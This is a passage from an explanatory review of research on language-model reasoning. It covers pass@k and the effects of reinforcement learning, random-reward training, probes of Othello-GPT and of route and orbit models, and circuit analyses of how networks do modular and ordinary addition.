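In practice they collect n attempts at each problem, with n at least k, and count the number c that are right. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a right one, and average the result over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A large k can turn a very weak ability into a near-perfect score. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A large k also raises the score from guessing. A model that works out all but two digits of a sum and guesses those two has a 1% chance of being right on a single attempt, but a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts.

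Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

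This can happen if training makes the model find some solutions reliably and stop finding others. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts, while the trained version solves 80 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 72% of the problems on average and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model would solve 80% at least once and the base model about 99%.

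Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, but these samples are too small to show much. The programming results are more convincing, because it is very hard to guess a program that passes all its tests.

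The pattern suggests that reinforcement learning, as these researchers used it, mostly made existing methods more reliable. By contrast, a model distilled by training on long chains of reasoning from a stronger model beat its base model at every k, so it had gained methods it previously lacked or hardly ever used. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about arithmetic, that reinforcement learning changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents errors internally.

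Training that only brings out a method the model already has can still make a large difference on a long problem. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes all of them about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes all 20 on the first attempt about 82% of the time. Users need that reliability because they usually can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

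### Rewards from a coin toss

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model has already stored, it might work even when the rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers.

*Spurious Rewards* explains the result as a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches the upper limit because no probability can exceed 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model's common habits become more common. Qwen2.5-Math often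 wrote its reasoning as computer code, and its answers tended to be right when it did.

Contamination is the main rival explanation, since this model had evidently seen many MATH-500 questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model towards retrieving stored answers. Training would then still bring out something the model had stored, but it would be remembered answers rather than a method. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, as this explanation predicts. It also reports a third view, that the effect of the limit is too small to matter and the gains depend on how strong the model already is. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

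The effect doesn't seem to be limited to Qwen. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing in the original experiments, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, each preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and put the answer on a marked line, though there was no problem to solve. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but it rose far less without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This training can't have taught the models any mathematics, so it must have brought out something they already had. Some of the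 gain may be better formatting, since a checker that looks for the answer on a marked line will miss a correct answer elsewhere.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original model prompted with a few worked examples. Otherwise, the training may only be making up for a poor starting prompt.

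### Marking the working and training in stages

In reply to Yue and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. A model that guesses two digits of a sum has a 92% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts under pass@k, which checks only the answer, but no chance under CoT-pass@k. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers does promote correct reasoning. If so, base models would look better at large k partly because their guesses have more chances to succeed.

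This is a fair correction for tests with short numerical answers. It applies less to the programming results, and the valid chains that Yue and colleagues found show that guessing doesn't explain all the mathematics results either. CoT-pass@k also requires a person or another model to mark the reasoning. Because a chain can be sound without having produced the answer, the measure rewards good written reasoning whether or not the model used it.

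Another reply is that the training was too short or too simple. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that prolonged training on varied tasks did this for a small model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of what a model can solve. A teacher then guides the model on problems near or beyond that limit, before reinforcement learning makes the new methods more reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the teacher's guidance resembles distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add methods, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can add them.

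Training on rewards alone can't do much with problems that a model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. But it might make such problems solvable in stages. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers may sometimes succeed with eleven digits, and once training has made that reliable, it may sometimes succeed with twelve. Each stage only makes an existing success more frequent, yet the model could end up adding thirty-digit numbers that its base model would never get right in any practical number of attempts. Researchers could test this with no teacher and no worked examples by comparing pass@k on thirty-digit sums before and after training. Lucky guesses would not affect the comparison, because a thirty-digit sum has more than 10^30 possible totals.

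## Probing for internal representations of the subject matter

The experiments with dots read intermediate values from the activity inside a network. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the numbers the network computes along the way. Probes can help show whether a model that gives right answers also represents what the answers are about, such as a carry, a game board or a street map.

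### Looking for a carry

Suppose we want to know whether a model works out carries when it adds ten-digit numbers. We run it on 10,000 random sums and record its activations at one layer, which are the values, often several thousand, that the layer computes at a given token. We label each recording by whether a carry enters the hundreds column, train a probe on 8,000 recordings and test it on the other 2,000.

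The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and predicts a carry if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the total measures how far a recording lies along it.

A probe could predict whether the tens column produces a carry with 95% accuracy even if the network had not computed any carries. The two tens digits determine the answer unless they add up to nine, which happens in one sum in ten. A probe that read only those digits, and had learned which pairs add up to ten or more, would therefore be about this accurate. Accuracy on the sums whose tens digits add up to nine is more informative, because such a probe would do little better than chance there.

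### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe the general problem that a complex enough probe, given enough training examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. The probe's success then shows what the probe learned rather than what the network computed.

Their remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a task with arbitrary answers. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

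| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

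For the carry, a suitable control would assign "yes" or "no" at random to each of the 100 possible pairs of tens digits. A probe that learned these random labels as accurately as the real ones would probably be memorising pairs.

Selectivity is still only a rough guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a network's activations may make the control task easy. The random labels depend on which word is present, so even a simple probe will score higher on the control if the network represents each word's identity clearly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of a description of the labels instead of relying on accuracy.

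### Changing the activation

Even an accurate and selective probe shows only that the information is present. Later layers may ignore it. Researchers therefore change the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. With a linear probe, they can add a multiple of its direction:

new activation = old activation + α × (direction of the probe)

Here α sets the strength of the change. In 4,736,205,918 + 2,895,471,366, the units column sends a carry to the tens column. If we push the activation towards "no carry", the tens digit should change from 8 to 7 and the other digits should stay the same. A garbled answer would only show that we had damaged the network.

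Deleting a direction is less conclusive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the information. The network may hold the same information along other directions, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that it ignores the information. Researchers should train a new probe after the deletion to check whether any of the information remains.

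### Othello-GPT

The best-known probing experiment concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

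Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its 60 tokens, one for each playable square, started with random values, so nothing indicated at the start that C4 is next to C5. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. On games outside the training data, the version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

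To test for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new model. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games that were not in its training data.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window and has heard many games called out, but has never seen the board. If the crow starts calling out legal moves, it must be keeping track of the discs somehow.

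Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board in the model's activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% in classifying the squares. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and illegal moves as errors. The model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

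They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data contains such a board, so this result is very hard to explain as recall of similar games.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. They found that the model represents each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. The representation of a black disc therefore changes every turn, so a linear probe for "black" can't track it. When they trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

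They could also edit the board by adding the probe's direction to the activations. After they changed the owner of a disc this way, the model made 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the more elaborate method. After they erased a disc, it made 0.02. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that their board features were very similar.

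### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the fully updated board. Reading legal moves from an updated board is therefore only part of the explanation. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so the model may be using shortcuts. Editing its internal board still changed its moves in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and shortcuts.

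Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network builds its representation of the board. They found a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the player who has just moved. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The same rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that each recognise, almost perfectly, a group of disc patterns that make one particular move legal. Their best guess is that the model uses many independent local rules, although they can't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

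In a reply to Lin and colleagues, a reader points out that a circuit that adds by finding all the carries in parallel would look much the same. Each of its checks looks like an isolated rule, though one short description generates them all. Another reader notes that a model with eight layers can't use the obvious method of updating the board 60 times in sequence.

The model therefore has one procedure rather than many rules if a short description generates its rules. The A4 rule is evidence against such a description, because a general rule for trapping discs should work anywhere on the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also reports that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, whereas an exact update rule shouldn't get worse as the game goes on.

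The resulting board, however, is less patchy than the rules that produce it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that the directions for different squares and owners are related, and used edits to test whether the model relies on this structure. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of Othello variants and found that a probe trained on the standard game could edit the board in a variant about as accurately as one trained on the variant itself.

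### A map of Manhattan

Legal moves are also weak evidence that a model represents the board coherently. Consider a game in which players drop discs into any column that isn't full, on a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate two stricter tests. The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. The first test, compression, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, as a model with a coherent map should. The second, distinction, applies when the intersections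 or destinations differ. Some continuation should then be possible after one route but not the other, and the test checks whether the model recognises it.

| Routes in training | Next turn legal (%) | Probe finds intersection (%) | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52 |
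| Random | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both compression and distinction. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time but scored badly on both. The distinction score is slightly unfair to this model because its training data contained no wasteful turns, so it could have had a perfect map and still given such turns a low probability.

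The detours avoid this problem. At each turn, the researchers had a 1% chance of replacing the model's choice with another legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. Routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third would have included a detour. Since 31% of the routes failed, most detours must have made the route fail, whereas a driver with a map would have found another way.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the models' routes. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the flaws in the model's map.

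The model trained on random routes was nevertheless by far the most robust, completing 97% of its routes even when detours replaced half the turns. In Othello, likewise, the model trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and still played almost perfectly after forced moves, whereas the championship model failed on all of these. This may be partly because the championship model had far fewer games to learn from. In Manhattan, however, the model trained on varied shortest routes had more than ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did little better, so the kind of route seems to matter more than the quantity. Shortest routes and expert games cover only a small share of the possible situations, and a model can predict them without learning the rest.

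### Orbits without gravity

A coherent model of a subject should also help with new questions about it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to much else besides. For a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force between them is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

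where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned anything like this law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

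They then trained the model further to predict forces, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

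The formulas don't show that the model had learned these laws, since the search will return a formula even for messy predictions. The comparison was also uneven. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the model couldn't have inferred the full force from positions alone. Acceleration would have been a fairer target. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out the effect of distance entirely.

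In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the model received the positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't have calculated distances accurately. When the researchers replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, the new model learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, its activations came to represent forces.

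This shows that the failure isn't inherent to such networks. But the researchers already knew that the answer was Newton's law, which needs only the recent past, so restricting the model to recent history pushed it towards that law. With a long history available, the model can predict just as well by continuing an ellipse, so training doesn't favour learning about forces.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also studied Othello. When they further trained a model to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They conclude that such models often recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves. This conflicts with the earlier probe results less than it seems to, because a probe that is 99.6% accurate on each square, with independent errors, would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time.

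In another test, the researchers gave each board a random label and trained models further on a small number of examples. They then scored how consistently each model gave the same answer to games that had reached the same board, where 1 is perfect. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, scored 0.703 if it had been trained on Othello before this test and 0.708 if it hadn't, so a board that is present in the activations doesn't necessarily guide what the network learns next.

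### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such faults are typical of networks trained in the usual way. The paper calls a representation fractured if it splits one regularity into separate, redundant pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. An adding model would have a fractured representation if it had learned carrying separately for each column, and an entangled one if further training on subtraction in one column spoiled addition in another.

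Some researchers challenge the belief that representations improve as models grow. A larger model may give better answers while its internal organisation stays poor. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests would miss this because two networks can agree on all the usual inputs and still respond differently when someone changes part of the computation.

Othello-GPT's many local rules for trapped discs look fractured, but its representations of the squares don't seem badly entangled. Researchers can change one square in the model's internal representation of the board and get almost exactly the legal moves for the new position, which would be unlikely if the squares were badly entangled. The hypothesis is a useful warning that an accurate model can still have poor internal representations, but the Othello results don't support it as a description of everything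 a network learns.

### Probes on larger models

There is less evidence from larger models, partly because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind ordinary text. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on compression.

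*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. The researchers therefore compared each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position.

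Each probe's score was how often it ranked a successful activation above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. All 50 real probes outscored the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen. The activations therefore contain information about whether they will help, beyond what their position in the chain indicates. This result is much narrower than finding a representation of a map or a board.

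The dot experiments on DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, also involved copying activity between problems, but most answers stayed the same.

### How the three accounts fare

When Othello-GPT's internal state was edited to represent an impossible board, it still predicted legal moves for that board. If it worked only by approximate retrieval, the edit should have produced nonsense. Retrieval is more plausible for the Othello model trained on championship games and for the taxi models trained on shortest routes, which failed on unfamiliar inputs.

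A model that reasons from a complete board or map should handle forced moves and detours, and should find related tasks easier to learn. The Othello model trained on random games comes closest to this account because it handles forced moves, even though its rules look piecemeal. The other models mostly fail these tests.

If training works as lossy compression, models should learn structure that is good enough for the training task but unreliable beyond it. This account fits the widest range of results, including models that predict orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity and models that represent a game board correctly only where it affects the legal moves. Models trained on varied data seem to learn more complete structure, perhaps because shortcuts fail more often on such data.

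Each of these small models was trained on one narrow subject. A large language model's training data also includes textbooks that state Newton's law and explain how to carry, so it may not have the same gaps. If its knowledge of addition were partial in the same way, a probe would find the right carry in most sums but not in those where the carry has to pass through a long row of nines.

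## Tracing the computation that produces an answer

A probe can detect a carry in a network's activity without showing which parts of the network computed it. To find those parts, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that performs an identifiable computation. In a transformer, the main parts are attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately using thousands of simple units called neurons.

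### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

The crudest method is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the output of one part of the model with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and runs the model again. If the model now gets sums wrong but still handles other text, the part probably matters for sums. The average is often the better replacement because later layers rarely receive zeros, so a zero may make them fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

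Activation patching is more specific. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to study four language models, with 226 − 68 as their main example. They first ran an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the output of every part. Then they ran 226 − 68 but replaced the output of a single part with its saved output from the other problem. If the part helps to produce the answer, the model should become less confident of 158 and more confident of 38. They scored each part by

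effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is the probability before the swap and P\* the probability after it. If the swap halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, the effect is 1.

The researchers kept only the parts with large effects and replaced the output of every other part with an average. In Llama3-8B, the remaining circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later MLP layers computed the answer. But the researchers used only problems that the model had solved, so the circuit explains the model's correct answers better than its mistakes.

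Finding the parts is easier than explaining what they do. The fullest explanations come from networks small enough to examine neuron by neuron.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. Accuracy on unseen examples often rose sharply long after the networks had got every training example right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count restarts at 12. In their task the count restarted at 113, so 75 + 60 is 135 − 113, or 22. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs.

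The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set. It began to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000.

### Adding by turning dials

The trained network adds by rotation, as if on five dials with 113 marks each. On each dial, the number n is at mark k × n, counting round the dial as often as necessary, and the five dials have k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first dial, the number 75 is at mark 33, because 14 × 75 = 1,050, which is nine full turns and 33 marks. The number 60 is at mark 49. Turning the dial by 33 marks and then by 49 brings it to mark 82, which is the mark for 22, the answer.

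The network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. If w is the angle 2πk/113, it combines the coordinates of a and b using the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the first dial, 75 is at 105.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.261 × −0.914) − (0.965 × 0.405) = −0.152, which is the cosine of 261.2 degrees, the position of 22.

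Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five dials. Each cosine is 1 if c sits exactly where that dial has stopped, and less than 1 otherwise. The table shows the scores of the right answer and two wrong ones for 75 + 60, giving every dial equal weight (the real network weights some dials more than others).

| k | Mark for 75 | Mark for 60 | Mark for the sum | Score of 22 | Score of 23 | Score of 30 |
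|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33 | 49 | 82 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 26 | 66 | 92 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 24 | 87 | 111 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 99 | 34 | 20 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 58 | 69 | 14 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | | | | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The numbers 22 and 30 are hard to distinguish on the first dial, where they sit on adjacent marks, but they are almost opposite each other on the second. Several dials together therefore identify the answer much more clearly than one could.

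The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions in the MLP layer's output that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

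This procedure is general, since it uses the same five dials for all 12,769 pairs, but it is very different from the method a person would use.

### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the network's final method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it at earlier stages of training. At each stage they erased the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should barely change the loss if the network relies on stored answers, but raise it sharply if the network relies on the dials. They also measured how well each earlier version did with only the five frequencies.

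Training had three phases. The network memorised until epoch 1,400. The dials then gradually took over on the training pairs until about epoch 9,400, although accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its stored answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. A tester who could only ask questions would have seen only memorisation for most of the time that the general method was forming.

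Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, drove the change. The dials need smaller weights than the stored answers do, so the networks eventually came to use the dials. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training data, accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together, with no delay.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits for this task by changing the training settings, and proposes one abstract algorithm that covers them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies whatever happened to start out well placed. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked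 Transformers* (2024), some other operations are harder to analyse because there is no known formula to compare the circuit with.

### How large a model must be to grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers with more than enough room to store their training set still generalised straight away, without memorising it first. Grokking therefore does not start as soon as a model is large enough to store its training set.

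They explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. For each model size, they measured how long a model takes to memorise random answers and to generalise on modular division, using training sets that hold the same number of bits. Larger models do both faster, but the memorising time drops more steeply. The memorising time depends almost entirely on how much of the model's capacity the training set would fill. By their fitted formula, a model takes about 37 epochs to memorise a set that fills a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise one that fills half.

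The smallest models therefore neither memorise nor generalise, somewhat larger ones generalise before they could have finished memorising, and still larger ones memorise first and grok later. Across ten versions of the task, each with a clock of a different prime size, the model size at which memorising and generalising take equally long closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). However, it overestimated that size, since grokking began at models about 32% smaller.

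The two curves should stop crossing once the clock has more than about 168 hours, so no model of any size would grok consistently. Song and Ye tested larger clocks and found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191 hours, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The cut-off is only approximate, but this is a respectable result for a prediction outside the range of the fitted data. The constants also have to be measured again for each task and training setup.

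If memorising and generalising compete in the same way in language models, size makes memorising easier but not inevitable. Their training text usually contains far more information than their weights can store, so they should generalise on most of it without a delay and memorise mainly what they see often. Nobody has yet measured how long memorising and generalising each take on ordinary text.

### A bag of heuristics

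Large language models learn to add without training on a table of sums, and their circuits look messier. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers of Llama3-8B were enough to get arithmetic right. Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

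None of these rules can solve 226 − 68 alone, but together they can. If one favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers from 130 to 165, then 158 is the only answer all three favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and describe it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of the answers.

They matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, then tested the rules by ablation. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell no further because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off the neurons for several of the rules that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons chosen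 at random.

The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. On problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support than on problems it got right. The model didn't lack relevant rules, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues examined published training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. They found that the rules built up gradually, and saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. But the earliest snapshot they examined could already do arithmetic, so they could have missed a memorising phase at the very start.

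One weakness is that people drew up the list of rules, and the researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the two overlapped by 60% or more. A neuron that does something less familiar could be mistaken for one that follows a familiar rule imperfectly. These models also read 226 as a single token. A child who learned a separate symbol for every number up to a thousand would find column addition difficult too. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method.

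### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found something much more like the dials. Each model represents a number from 0 to 99 by its position on four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and its position on a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix.

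For 36 + 59, the dial with ten marks turns by 6 and then by 9, which leaves it at 5. The dial with 100 marks stops at 95. A perfectly precise network would need only this dial, but 95 and 96 are less than 4 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn one into the other. The two numbers are 36 degrees apart on the dial with ten marks and opposite each other on the dial with two.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the final position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the model's activity for the first number, then patched the fitted version into a run on a different sum. This had up to 86% of the effect of patching in the real activity, compared with 37% for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted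 to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the result doesn't come from fitting a very flexible curve.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't managed to either. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities for this step. They also think the helix could be one of several methods that a model uses together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where it had less influence on the answer. The helix explains less about other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and discarding the remainder.

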